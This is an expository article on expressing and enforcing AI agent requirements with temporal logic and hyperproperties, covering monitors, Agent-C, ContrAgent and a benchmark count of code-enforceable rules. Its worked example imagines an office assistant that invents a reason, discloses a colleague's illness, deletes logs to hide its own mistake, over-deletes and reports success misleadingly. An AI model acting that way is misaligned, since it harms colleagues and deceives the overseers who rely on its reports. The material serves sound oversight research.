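# Agent requirements that the order of tool calls cannot express

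## Tool-call traces and the rules written over them

An AI agent, in current usage, is a large language model that can act through software as well as produce text. Its developer gives it a list of tools, which are functions such as "search the mailbox", "issue a refund" or "delete these files", and the model calls one by writing its name and arguments in a fixed format. Some of these actions move money or destroy data, so developers write rules for agents, many of which concern order. For example, an agent may not access an account before the customer has proved who they are, or delete anything before a confirmation. Writing such rules in temporal logic, which computer scientists have used since the 1970s to specify how programs behave over time, makes them exact enough for a program to enforce.

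People who give work to an assistant also expect things that have little to do with order. They expect it to send truthful messages, not spread private matters around the office, not pursue any aim they have forbidden, and do roughly as much as they asked. How far temporal rules can express these expectations depends on the terms the rules are built from.

### Agents and their traces

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) describes an agent as a language model that maps text to text, a tool runner that executes calls and holds the tools' data, and a runtime that carries text between the two. The model receives a prompt and writes an output. If the output contains a tool call, the runtime extracts it, the tool runner executes it, which may change the data, and the runtime appends the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model writes an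 output without a tool call. That output goes to the user, and the session ends.

A *run* is one complete execution of the agent and its environment, including facts that nobody logs, such as why a customer wanted a refund. A *trace* is the logged part of a run, consisting of the messages and the sequence of tool calls with their arguments and results. Systems differ in what they log. At each step, Kamath and colleagues record the tool, its input, its output, and selected facts about the tools' data just before the call. They include these facts because the call history may lack information needed to check a rule, such as which card originally paid for an order.

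Whoever writes a rule over these records first chooses *atomic propositions*, yes-or-no statements that a program evaluates at each step, such as "the agent called the refund tool", "the amount was at most 42 dollars" or "the result contained the word *error*". The rule depends only on which propositions are true at each step. If "the agent called the refund tool" is the only proposition, a 5-dollar refund and a 5,000-dollar refund count as the same step. Two traces with the same true propositions at the same steps satisfy exactly the same formulas, however much the records differ otherwise.

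### Linear temporal logic on finite traces

Amir Pnueli's linear temporal logic (LTL), introduced in 1977, describes infinite sequences, which suits an operating system better than an assistant that finishes a task and stops. LTLf is the variant for finite sequences. Work on agents now cites the account of it in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013). LTLf formulas combine atomic propositions using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and four temporal operators.

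| Formula | Name | It holds at step *i* when |
|---|---|---|
| X p | next | a step *i*+1 exists and p holds there |
| F p | eventually | p holds at step *i* or at some later step |
| G p | always | p holds at step *i* and at every later step to the end |
| p U q | until | q holds at some step *j*, no earlier than *i*, and p holds at every step from *i* up to but not including *j* |

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula holds at the trace's first step. X and U are the only basic temporal operators. F p abbreviates "true U p", and G p abbreviates ¬F ¬p.

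At the last step of a trace, X p is false whatever p is, because there is no next step. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on an infinite sequence G F p means that p keeps recurring forever, but on a finite one it means only that p holds at the last step. These effects are easy to overlook, so translating even a simple office rule by intuition is risky.

Take "a refund only after approval". The obvious formula is ¬refund U approve: no refund until an approval. But U requires its right-hand side to happen, so a session in which the customer merely asked about opening hours, and nobody approved anything, would count as a violation. The rule most people have in mind is

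(¬refund U approve) ∨ G ¬refund,

which also accepts a session with no refund at all. For any two propositions, "a before b" will stand for (¬b U a) ∨ G ¬b. Note that one approval covers any number of later refunds under this formula. A developer who wants a fresh approval each time has to write a longer one.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses the example "every search followed by a citation" for agents and writes it as G(search → F cite). Ten searches followed by a single citation satisfy this formula. F also accepts the current step, so a citation in the same step as the search would count. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024), a paper on rules for business processes, therefore writes the pattern as G(a → X F b), which requires b to come strictly later. The two versions agree when each step holds one call and no call is both a search and a citation.

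"At most two transfers" needs nesting:

¬F(transfer ∧ X F(transfer ∧ X F transfer)).

In words, no transfer is followed later by a second transfer and then, later still, by a third. LTLf contains no numbers, so the formula grows with the limit, and the one for "at most fifty" would be unreadable. A practical solution, used in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), is to keep a counter outside the formula and treat "the count is at most two" as an atomic proposition.

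LTLf cannot describe some patterns of steps. It has exactly the power of first-order logic over finite ordered sequences, so no LTLf formula picks out the traces with an even number of steps, although a regular expression can. De Giacomo and Vardi closed this gap with a richer logic, LDLf, whose satisfiability problem has no higher complexity. But LDLf uses the same atomic propositions, so although it can distinguish more patterns of steps, it cannot express anything more about what is inside a step.

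### From formula to monitor

A formula defines which traces are acceptable. To check a live session, a developer converts the formula into a *monitor*, a program that reads the trace step by step and reports whether it violates the rule. The conversion relies on the standard result, restated in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026), that every LTLf formula has a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. The automaton has a finite set of states, with one marked as the start and a subset marked as accepting, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and each set of true propositions. The monitor stores the current state and updates it at each step by evaluating the propositions and looking up the next state in the table. If the session ends in an accepting state, the trace satisfies the formula.

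A monitor for the rule "approve before refund" needs only three states. It starts in *waiting*, moves to *cleared* on an approval or *violated* on a refund, and stays in *waiting* on any other step. Once it reaches *cleared* or *violated*, it stays there. *Waiting* and *cleared* are accepting states. If an agent looks up an order, refunds it and then obtains approval, the monitor stays in *waiting* after the lookup, moves to *violated* on the refund, and remains there after the approval. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart derive a machine of the same shape for a rule about C++ programs that no thread may start before initialisation has finished.

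The monitor for "at most two transfers" has four states, for zero, one, two and more than two transfers. The monitor for citations has two states, *nothing owed* and *citation owed*. A search moves it to *citation owed*, and a citation moves it back to *nothing owed*. Only *nothing owed* is accepting, and the monitor can reach it from either state.

"Never" and "eventually" behave differently during a session because of that missing dead end. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) uses four verdicts. A rule is permanently violated if no continuation of the trace can repair it, and temporarily violated if some continuation can. It can likewise be permanently or temporarily satisfied. The rule G ¬p, "p never happens", is permanently violated as soon as p happens, because every continuation contains that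 step. The rule F p, "p eventually happens", can be at most temporarily violated while the session is open, because the next step might be p. That violation becomes final only when the session ends. A single occurrence of p permanently satisfies F p, whereas G ¬p can be permanently satisfied only once the session is over.

A program that sits between the model and its tools can therefore block a call that would break a "never" rule. With an "eventually" rule, it can remind the agent or flag the unmet rule when the agent tries to finish, but no single call breaks the rule. If the rule has a deadline, a specific step can break it. For example, G(search → X cite) requires a citation at the step immediately after each search, so a monitor can detect a violation as soon as that step is something else.

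Monitor size is seldom an obstacle. Bauer and colleagues, working with the original LTL, show that a monitor's size can be doubly exponential in the length of its formula in the worst case. But when they built monitors for a widely used collection of specification patterns, almost all had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined.

### Agent-C, a working enforcer

Kamath and colleagues built a system of this kind, Agent-C, and released it in December 2025. Developers write its rules with five predicates (Before, After, Seq, Forall and Exists) instead of LTLf formulas. Agent-C translates the rules into first-order logic and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of constraints on numbers, strings and other values can all be true at once. The Before predicate means that for every time *t* at which the agent calls tool P, there is an earlier time *t′* at which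 it called tool P′. Without the arguments, this is "P′ before P" as defined above.

The predicate becomes useful when it covers the arguments. In the retail example, the agent may fetch an order's details only if it has already looked up the user by email. The rule also requires that the lookup succeeded, that the order exists, and that this user owns it. In one test, a customer named Sofia Li asked to return a camera. DynaGuard, a guardrail that uses a second language model to compare behaviour with a plain-English policy, let the agent fetch and disclose the order without authenticating her. Agent-C rejected the same call and steered the model to authenticate her first.

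Agent-C intervenes before each call executes. It appends the proposed call to the trace and uses the solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, it discards the call and has the model generate another. It does this by backing up to the tool's name if it has access to the model's token probabilities, and by prompting the model again if it does not. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C checks whether the rules allow the trace to stop there, and marks the session as an error if they don't. This final check catches unmet After rules, because an "eventually" requirement could still be met until then.

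In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks (115 in retail, 50 in airline booking), and on 34 adversarial cases of their own. Conformance to the policies rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. A theorem in the paper guarantees the 100% for every session that ends normally, assuming that no other process alters the tools' data meanwhile. The guarantee covers only the rules that someone has written down, using the propositions chosen for them. The share of tasks completed within policy also rose, from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5 in the ICLR version of the paper (the December version has higher figures and gains of similar size), so strict enforcement of order need not make an agent less useful.

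### A morning's work in seven steps

An office assistant has access to a manager's calendar and mailbox and the team's shared drive. The manager asks it to tell the team why Friday's review has moved and to free 10 GB on the drive. The request produces the following trace:

1. `read_calendar("Friday review")` returns: moved to Tuesday at 10:00 by Omar, no reason given.
2. `read_mail("review")` returns one message, from Priya to the manager: "I start chemotherapy on Friday, so I will miss the review."
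3. `send_email(team)` with the text "Friday's review has moved to Tuesday at 10:00 because Priya is starting chemotherapy" returns: sent.
4. `list_files("shared drive")` returns three folders: `old_exports` (12 GB), `project_archive` (185 GB) and `import_logs` (3 GB).
5. `ask_confirmation("Delete old files to free space on the shared drive?")` returns: yes.
6. `delete_files(old_exports, project_archive, import_logs)` returns: 200 GB freed.
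7. The assistant reports to the manager: "I have told the team why the review moved and freed the space you asked for."

Let *read* be true at a step that reads the calendar or the mail, *send* at a step that emails the team, *list* at a step that lists files, *delete* at a step that deletes them, and *confirm* at a step where the manager says yes. A careful developer might impose three rules: *read* before *send*, *list* before *delete*, and *confirm* before *delete*.

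The trace satisfies all three rules. For ¬send U read, *read* is true at step 1, and no email precedes it. (A stricter rule could require reading the mailbox in particular, which happens at step 2, still before the email.) For ¬delete U list, *list* is true at step 4, and steps 1 to 3 delete nothing. For ¬delete U confirm, *confirm* is true at step 5, and steps 1 to 4 delete nothing. The three monitors reach permanent satisfaction at steps 1, 4 and 5, so the deletion the assistant proposes at step 6 cannot violate any of the rules. The trace would also satisfy a rule that compared arguments and allowed the assistant to delete only folders returned by an earlier listing.

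The manager could still have four complaints. First, the email gave a false reason for moving the review. Omar had moved it because the budget figures were late, but he had told nobody this in writing, and the assistant assumed the reason was Priya's absence. Second, the email told a whole team about an illness that Priya had mentioned only to her manager. Third, the assistant deleted the files to hide that it had botched a data import the week before, of which `import_logs` held the only record. Fourth, it deleted far too much, removing 200 GB when the request was for 10 and deleting `old_exports` alone would have freed 12.

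## Two tests for whether a requirement is a property of a trace

All four of the manager's complaints concern a trace that satisfied its three ordering rules. A better rule over the same trace would have caught some of these faults, but no rule over that trace could have caught the others. To tell the two kinds of fault apart, we need a definition of "rule over traces" that does not depend on the language the rule is written in.

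### Trace properties

A *trace property* is a set of traces, namely the acceptable ones. A system satisfies the property if every trace it can produce is in the set. Each LTLf formula defines such a set, but most sets have no formula, including the set of traces with an even number of steps. The definition also doesn't require that a program be able to decide whether a trace is in the set. "Every email is in good taste" is a trace property if each possible email counts as either tasteful or not, even if nobody can write a program that tells which.

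*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines two basic kinds of trace property. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states, in which a finished execution repeats its last state forever. A *safety* property forbids some bad thing, and every execution that violates it has a finite beginning with no continuation in the set. A *liveness* property requires some good thing, and every finite beginning has at least one continuation in the set. The formula ¬refund U approve combines the two. Its safety part is the weaker formula (¬refund U approve) ∨ G ¬refund, which requires that no refund comes before an approval. Its liveness part is F approve, which requires that an approval eventually happens.

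Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L contain every execution except those that are in S but not in P. The executions in both S and L are then exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If some beginning had none, all its continuations would be in S but not in P, and removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P. This would contradict the choice of S as the smallest.

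The theorem covers all sets of executions, including those defined by what an email means. So the division into safety and liveness does not separate the manager's complaints from the ordering rules. "Never tell the team about a colleague's illness" is a safety property, just like "never delete before a confirmation".

### Same trace, different verdicts

The *indistinguishability test* identifies some requirements that are not properties of a trace. If two runs leave the same trace but only one meets a requirement, no property of that trace expresses the requirement.

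To prove this, let tr(r) be the trace that run r leaves. Suppose a set of traces P expresses the requirement, so that a run r meets it exactly when tr(r) is in P. If tr(r) = tr(s) for two runs r and s, then either that trace is in P and both runs meet the requirement, or it is not in P and neither run does.

The first complaint is about the false reason in the email. In the actual run, Omar moved the review because the budget figures were late. In a second run, he moves it because Priya will be away, and again writes nothing down. The assistant makes the same calls, gets the same results and sends the same email, but the reason it gives is false in the actual run and true in the second. Neither a formula over the seven steps nor a judge model (a language model asked to assess the trace) can give the right answer for both runs. A judge model could detect that nothing the assistant had read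 supported the reason, but requiring the assistant to give only reasons it has read is different from requiring the reason to be true.

The converse also holds for any requirement that each run meets or fails on its own. If no two runs with the same trace get different verdicts, let P be the set of traces left by runs that meet the requirement. Any run whose trace is in P shares that trace with a run that meets the requirement, so it meets the requirement too. The test therefore catches every requirement of this kind that is not a property of a trace. When the requirement is such a property, P may still have no LTLf formula and no practical monitor.

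The result depends on what the log contains. If it held only tool names, an email saying "Friday's review has moved to Tuesday at 10:00" would leave the same trace as the one that mentions chemotherapy, and no rule over that log could forbid disclosing an illness. The traces differ if the log includes the message texts. The two runs with different reasons would also leave different traces if the calendar stored Omar's reason. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) adds information to the trace in this way to express access control as a trace property. A sequence of operations does not show who had the right to perform them, so the paper includes in every state a matrix of who may do what to which object.

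Which runs are possible also matters. If the calendar software rejected any change without a stated reason, neither run could occur as described, and the pair would prove nothing about that office.

### Hyperproperties and noninterference

Some requirements apply to a system as a whole. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of requiring a mean response time under a second. This is a trace property if the mean is taken within each execution, but not if it is taken over all executions, because fast executions can then offset a slow one. They define a *hyperproperty* as a set of sets of traces. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all the system's traces is one of those sets.

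Every trace property P has an equivalent hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P, which Clarkson and Schneider call its *lift*. A system satisfies the lift exactly when all its traces are in P, so checking each trace separately is enough. Some hyperproperties cannot be checked this way. The standard example, from computer security, is *noninterference*, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that the actions of users with a high security clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance see.

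In the office, Priya's message to her manager is high and the team's inbox is low. Suppose the manager requires that the team be unable to learn from the assistant's emails whether Priya is ill. Here are three possible runs, alike in everything that the table leaves out:

| Run | Priya's message to the manager | The assistant's email to the team |
|---|---|---|
| A | She starts chemotherapy on Friday | The review has moved to Tuesday |
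| B | She is going to a wedding on Friday | The review has moved to Tuesday |
| C | She is going to a wedding on Friday | The review has moved to Tuesday; Priya is at a wedding on Friday |

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, a logic for such comparisons. It adds two quantifiers to linear temporal logic (LTL). "∀π" means "for every trace π of the system" and "∃π" means "for some trace π". Each atomic proposition carries the name of the trace it is about, so p_π means that p holds on π at the current step. The temporal operators advance along all the named traces together, so the first step of one trace is compared with the first step of another, and the second with the second. Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski (2013) point out in *A temporal logic of security* that putting a single ∀π in front of an ordinary LTL formula makes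 it a HyperLTL formula. Like LTL, HyperLTL describes infinite traces, so a finished session again repeats its last step.

One variant of noninterference, called *noninference*, has a short formula in Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*:

∀π ∃π′ G(¬h_π′ ∧ (l_π ↔ l_π′) ∧ (o_π ↔ o_π′)).

For the assistant, let h mean "the assistant reads a message about an illness", l mean "the calendar shows that the review has moved", and o mean "the assistant tells the team why Priya is away". The formula requires that for every trace π, the system has a trace π′ in which the assistant never reads about an illness, but the calendar and what the team sees are the same as in π at every step. The team therefore cannot conclude from what it sees that the assistant read about an illness.

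Suppose that A and B are the assistant's only possible runs. If π is A, B can serve as π′, because it contains no illness and the team receives the same email. If π is B, B itself can serve as π′. The system therefore satisfies the formula. Now suppose that A and C are the only possible runs. If π is A, neither run can serve as π′, because A contains the illness and C's email differs from A's by including the reason Priya is away. The system therefore violates the formula. This violation matches a real leak. When the email omits the reason, a colleague who knows that the assistant passes on harmless reasons can infer that this one was not harmless.

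Neither LTL nor the older branching-time logics can express this comparison. LTL formulas describe one trace at a time. The branching-time logic CTL\* has quantifiers over paths, but Clarkson and colleagues show that its second quantifier discards the path that the first chose, so no formula can compare the two.

### Same run, different systems

Run A was identical in both systems. The same message arrived and the same email went out, with nothing private in it. Yet A was acceptable when B was possible and unacceptable when C replaced B. Under the *system-dependence test*, a requirement is not a property of single runs if the verdict on an unchanged run changes when other possible runs are added or removed.

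A property of single runs is a set P of runs, and A satisfies the property exactly when A belongs to P. That does not depend on whether B or C can happen, so logging more does not help. Even a complete record of the model's computations during A would be the same in both systems.

Removing runs from a system can make it violate a hyperproperty that it satisfied before, but never a trace property, because each remaining trace still satisfies the property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs do not depend on the secret. A program that always outputs the secret bit does only what the first program could also do, yet it leaks the secret. A well-meant office rule could cause the same problem. If the assistant's possible runs are A, B and C, noninference holds, because B matches A. Adding the rule "explain an absence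 whenever the reason is not medical" removes B and leaves A and C, which is the leaky system.

Other versions of noninterference judge the system with all three runs differently. *Observational determinism* requires any two traces that start with the same harmless input to look the same to the low user throughout:

∀π ∀π′ (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G(o_π ↔ o_π′).

Runs B and C violate this formula even though Priya is at a wedding in both. A language model's wording varies from one session to the next, so a formula this strict would reject harmless variation along with leaks. The noninference formula is too weak, because its ∃π′ requires only that some matching run exist, and run A satisfies it as long as run B is possible. If the assistant gives the reason in 99 out of 100 wedding cases, its silence is strong evidence of illness, but the formula still holds. Clarkson and colleagues had not yet extended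 their logics to probabilities in 2014, but Finkbeiner's 2025 overview discusses probabilistic extensions.

Noninterference can also forbid too much. A password checker has to reveal whether a password is correct, so Clarkson and colleagues give a formula that permits only this release and otherwise requires observational determinism. The manager could similarly permit the assistant to say that Priya is away but not why. The logic can express such an exception once someone has decided what to allow.

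Two sessions can be enough to prove a violation of observational determinism, and a tester can produce them by changing Priya's message and comparing the emails. A violation of noninference is harder to prove, because the tester has to show that no matching run exists. Model checkers do this by searching a finite graph of everything the system can do. Clarkson and colleagues' prototype handled systems of up to 10 states in about ten seconds but did not scale to 1,000 states. Nobody has such a graph for an agent built on a large language model, so testers can only sample its runs.

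*Self-composition*, which Koleini and colleagues use, turns some comparisons between runs back into ordinary trace properties. It runs copies of a system side by side and joins their traces step by step, so that the sequences 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 become (1,4), (2,5), (3,6). A requirement on every pair of runs is then a trace property of the doubled system. Clarkson and colleagues doubted that this would work for formulas that need both "for every" and "for some" over infinite executions. In the talk *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)*, Schneider describes extending self-composition to a larger class of hyperproperties, including those he had seen that express security conditions. A monitor that watches a single session still does not see the second run.

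### What HyperLTL cannot express

HyperLTL cannot express every hyperproperty, just as LTLf cannot express every trace property. The simplest example, from *The First-Order Logic of Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Zimmermann, 2016), is the requirement that p be false on every trace at some shared step after the first. If p means "the project archive has no valid backup", the archive must have a valid backup at that same step in every possible run. This is in effect a requirement about knowledge, because a person who could see only a clock would know at that step that the backup existed.

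In HyperLTL, the trace quantifiers come before the temporal operators, so the formula ∀π X F ¬p_π allows a different step for each trace. Quantifying over two traces, as in ∀π ∀π′ X F(¬p_π ∧ ¬p_π′), only guarantees that any two traces share a step where p is false. For example, three runs could each have a backup at two of steps 2, 3 and 4, with a different step missing in each run, and no backups from step 5 on. Any two of these runs share a step with a backup, but all three do not. With more quantifiers, a larger set of runs can satisfy the formula in the same way without all sharing a step.

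This example only rules out the most obvious formulas. Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat (2014) give the general proof in *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics*. For every number n greater than 1, they construct two systems, one with the property and one without, that no formula shorter than n can distinguish. Conversely, they prove that some HyperLTL formulas have no equivalent in temporal logic with a knowledge operator, because that logic cannot follow two runs together over a stretch of time. Clarkson and colleagues had claimed that HyperLTL includes a common logic of knowledge and time. Bozzelli and colleagues reconcile this claim with their general proof by noting that the claim relies on an extended semantics, in which path quantifiers can also quantify over propositions.

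Adding quantifiers over propositions openly removes this limit. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Realizing ω-regular Hyperproperties*, study such a logic, HyperQPTL, in which a formula can introduce a new proposition b that is the same on all traces. The backup requirement becomes

∃b ∀π (X F b ∧ G(b → ¬p_π)),

where b marks the common step. HyperQPTL covers the usual temporal logics of knowledge, and an algorithm can still decide whether a finite system satisfies a formula.

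Requirements that change partway through a run are harder to express. In *Flavours of Sequential Information Flow*, Bartocci, Ferrère and colleagues (2021) studied a two-phase requirement in which one output must not depend on a secret before a change of state, and another output must not depend on it afterwards. For example, emails to the team must not depend on Priya's diagnosis until she announces her leave, and emails to clients must not depend on it after that. This requirement can be read in several ways, depending on what the observer can see and whether the change happens at the same time in every run, and HyperLTL cannot express most of them. All of them are still hyperproperties, because Clarkson and Schneider's definition covers every property of a set of traces.

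### Five things that the order of calls leaves out

A verdict may depend on five things besides the order of tool names. The right-hand column shows whether the requirement is a trace property once those five things are available.

| What the verdict needs | Example from the manager's morning | A trace property then? |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of content | The email mentions nobody's illness | Yes, over the existing trace |
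| Facts outside the log | The reason in the email is Omar's real reason | Yes, over a trace that also records his reason |
| The agent's inner state | The assistant did not delete the logs to hide its mistake | Yes, if its aim is a fact about that one run and the trace records it |
| Other possible runs | The team cannot infer from the emails whether Priya is ill | No |
| A norm or value judgement | The assistant deleted no more than was reasonable | Yes, once someone fixes a standard that refers only to the run |

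The text of an email is already in the trace, so a rule about its meaning needs only a *semantic proposition*, an atomic proposition whose truth depends on what a text means. If *ill* stands for "this email mentions an illness", the rule against sending such an email is G(send → ¬ill). Whether this rule is a trace property does not depend on how reliably a program can evaluate *ill*. Omar's reason is not in the trace, so somebody has to add it, which may be impossible in practice.

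The agent's inner state is a harder case. Two runs can contain the same seven steps while the assistant wants to free space in one and to hide a botched import in the other. By the indistinguishability test, the existing trace is therefore not enough. If an aim is a state the model is in during that run, a richer trace could record it. But some definitions of mental states refer to other runs. In logics of knowledge, for example, an agent knows p when p is true in every run it cannot tell apart from the actual one. Under such a definition, the system-dependence test applies too.

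When the verdict depends on other possible runs, recording more facts about the actual run is not enough to determine it. A developer could make the verdict a function of the trace by copying a description of the whole system into every step. But the trace would then change whenever the system did, and checking the requirement would still mean comparing possible runs.

Neither test works for norms, because both assume a settled standard for the verdicts. Two managers may agree on every fact about the deletion and still disagree about whether 200 GB was too much. A standard such as "free at most twice the space requested" resolves the disagreement and is a trace property, because it can be checked from the numbers in steps 4 and 6. Applying a standard that compares the deletion with the alternatives available to the assistant requires knowing what those alternatives were.

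"Ordering cannot express this requirement" can therefore mean several things. The weakest is that no LTLf formula over tool names expresses the requirement, as when a run must have an even number of steps. It may also mean, in order of increasing strength, that no property of the sequence of tool names expresses it, that no property of the logged trace does, or that no property of a single run does, however complete the record. Each claim implies the ones before it, because the run determines the trace and the trace determines the tool names. In any of these cases, the requirement may also depend on a norm.

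Each claim needs different evidence. Two sessions with the same tool names but different emails show that tool names are not enough, and a developer can respond by adding a proposition. Showing that the logged trace is not enough requires describing two possible runs with identical logs, and the remedy is to log more. The evidence for the strongest claim is one run that gets different verdicts in two systems. Adding to that run's log will not help, so the developer has to compare what the agent does across sessions.

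## How many written agent requirements escape symbolic checks

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University collected written requirements for agents and counted how many ordinary program code could enforce. They call such code a *symbolic guardrail*. It follows fixed steps, so a developer can prove that certain actions will never get past it, whereas a judge model can only make those actions less likely.

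### The Carnegie Mellon count

The study began with a search of papers from January 2022 to March 2026, which found 80 benchmarks (sets of test tasks for comparing agents) for agent security or safety. Of these, 49 (61%) state no requirements, and 19 (24%) state only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only seven contain requirements definite enough to check against an agent's actions. Two of the seven have rules that apply only to single tasks, and four of the other five concern customer service.

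Hong and colleagues chose CAR-bench, which covers in-car voice assistants, and τ²-bench, the most widely used of those four and a successor to the τ-bench used to test Agent-C. To widen the range, they added MedAgentBench, which tests a medical records assistant and had no safety policy. Language models wrote one for the study. GPT-5.2 produced 50 requirements from a description of the assistant and its tools, and an automated hazard analysis added 38 more.

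They then went through the three policies item by item, setting aside statements that only give information and demands that no agent behaviour could meet. They asked whether any of six mechanisms could enforce each of the 126 remaining requirements. The simplest is API validation, which checks a call before it runs, for example by confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The others are constraints on the format of calls, hard-coded confirmation dialogues, fixed message templates, temporal logic, and information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and stops it from reaching the wrong place.

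| Benchmark | Who wrote the policy | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (airline bookings) | The benchmark's developers | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench (in-car assistant) | The benchmark's developers | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | Language models, for the study | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | | 126 | 93 (74%) |

API validation alone covers 81% of the enforceable requirements in τ²-bench, 65% in CAR-bench and 47% in MedAgentBench. Only five of the 93 enforceable requirements need temporal logic or information-flow control, and all five come from the policy that language models wrote. In the two policies written by people, code could enforce 59 of 69 requirements (86%).

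More than five of the rules are about order, because the figure of five counts only those that need special machinery. "Confirm before cancel" is an ordering rule, enforced by a dialogue that must come before the cancellation, but the study classifies it under confirmation dialogues. An API check can also replace a temporal formula when a database stores the relevant history. For example, "No cancellation once the customer has flown" is about order, but the code only has to look up the flight's status.

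Hong and colleagues list threats to the validity of their count. They had few benchmarks to choose from, a model wrote the medical policy, no expert reviewed the hazard analysis, and benchmark requirements may differ from what companies need. They also note that their list of mechanisms may be incomplete, so they call 74% a conservative lower bound. That description is a little generous, because they built no guardrail for ten of the 34 MedAgentBench requirements they counted as enforceable. Building those guardrails would have taken medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug. An expert could supply the units, so counting the ten as enforceable is defensible, but without them the total falls to 66%.

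### What the code could not enforce

*Persona and style* is one of four themes that recur among the other 33 requirements. For example, a medical assistant must stay neutral and not offer medical judgement. Code can search a reply for forbidden phrases, but it can miss a medical judgement like "that looks fine to me", which contains no medical words.

Another is *no hallucination*. The τ²-bench policy forbids the agent to give any information that did not come from the user or the tools. The office assistant would have broken this rule with the reason it gave the team for moving the review. A monitor would need a proposition such as "every claim in this message has support in an earlier step", and evaluating it means comparing what two texts mean. (The policy engine *Sapien* (2026) puts a question of this sort to a judge model.)

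Some rules require *common sense* to apply. For example, the airline agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A customer who says "This is ridiculous, what are you going to do about it?" may or may not be making an explicit request. A developer could require the exact word "compensation", but that would enforce a different rule.

*Procedure-following* is the exception because it concerns order, which temporal logic is designed to express. An agent booking a flight must first obtain the user's details and then the details of the trip. The formula is "*user* before *trip*", but it is hard to tell at which step *trip* becomes true. A program can enforce "authenticate before using any other tool" because authentication is a tool call whose name appears in the trace. Trip details, however, come up in conversation. A customer who opens with "I have to be at my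 sister's wedding in Denver on the 14th" may have already given them, and somebody has to interpret the sentence to decide. Hong and colleagues suggest splitting the agent into one sub-agent per stage, so that moving to the next stage becomes an event a program can recognise.

In all these examples, the trace already contains the text that needs interpreting, so the requirements are still trace properties, built from semantic propositions.

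### ContrAgent and its fixed propositions

ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues released in September 2026, is a good test of how far a monitor can get without interpretation. Its rules are LTLf formulas over a fixed list of about twenty kinds of proposition, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an argument, result or message matches a text pattern, whether the caller holds a permission, and whether a count, amount or length is within a limit. A language model helps write the rules, but no language model checks them. A pattern for "chemotherapy" would have caught the assistant's email to the team, but not if the email had said "Priya is starting treatment at the oncology clinic" instead.

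On SOPBench, which tests whether agents follow written operating procedures in seven customer-service domains, this is enough. Some of its tasks ask for things that the procedure permits, and others for things it forbids. Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks per domain with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
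| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model as the agent, the prompt alone blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The second language model was safe mainly because it refused so much. Language models also misjudge rules that need no interpretation. *NOMOS* (2026), a paper on compiling written policies into checks on tool calls, counted 77 disagreements, and in 30 of them the judge model had misjudged a structural clause.

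R-Judge consists of 571 records of agent sessions, 301 of them unsafe, covering ten types of risk. ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for human judges. Xiao and colleagues describe the records it missed as semantic rather than procedural, and say that a fixed check on tool calls cannot identify them as unsafe.

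They also replayed recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the material an agent reads contains hostile instructions. ContrAgent cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% without any component to detect those instructions. In 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. The agent instead did harm through what it wrote in its reply or by neglecting the task, so a monitor of tool calls had nothing to block.

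Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 unsafe SOPBench traces from 23 models, and ContrAgent caught 75.1% of them. When they gave it a perfect reading of its most influential proposition, which records whether the action the task was about had succeeded, the share rose to 75.4%. A program already reads that proposition straight from a tool's result, so there was almost no error to remove. The researchers attribute the quarter that ContrAgent still missed to gaps in the coverage of the rules, so for these procedures a developer would gain more from better rules than from a better reading of each step. The experiment does not show how much a better reading of messages would help on R-Judge, where the researchers acknowledge that meaning does matter.

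### Right outcome, broken rules

Enforcing checkable rules is useful because agents don't reliably follow them otherwise. Hong and colleagues put each benchmark's full policy in the prompts of GPT-4o and GPT-5, but the agents still broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model, the tools and whether the simulated user was trying to make them misbehave. The guardrails made such violations impossible by construction, and the agents completed at least as many tasks with them as without.

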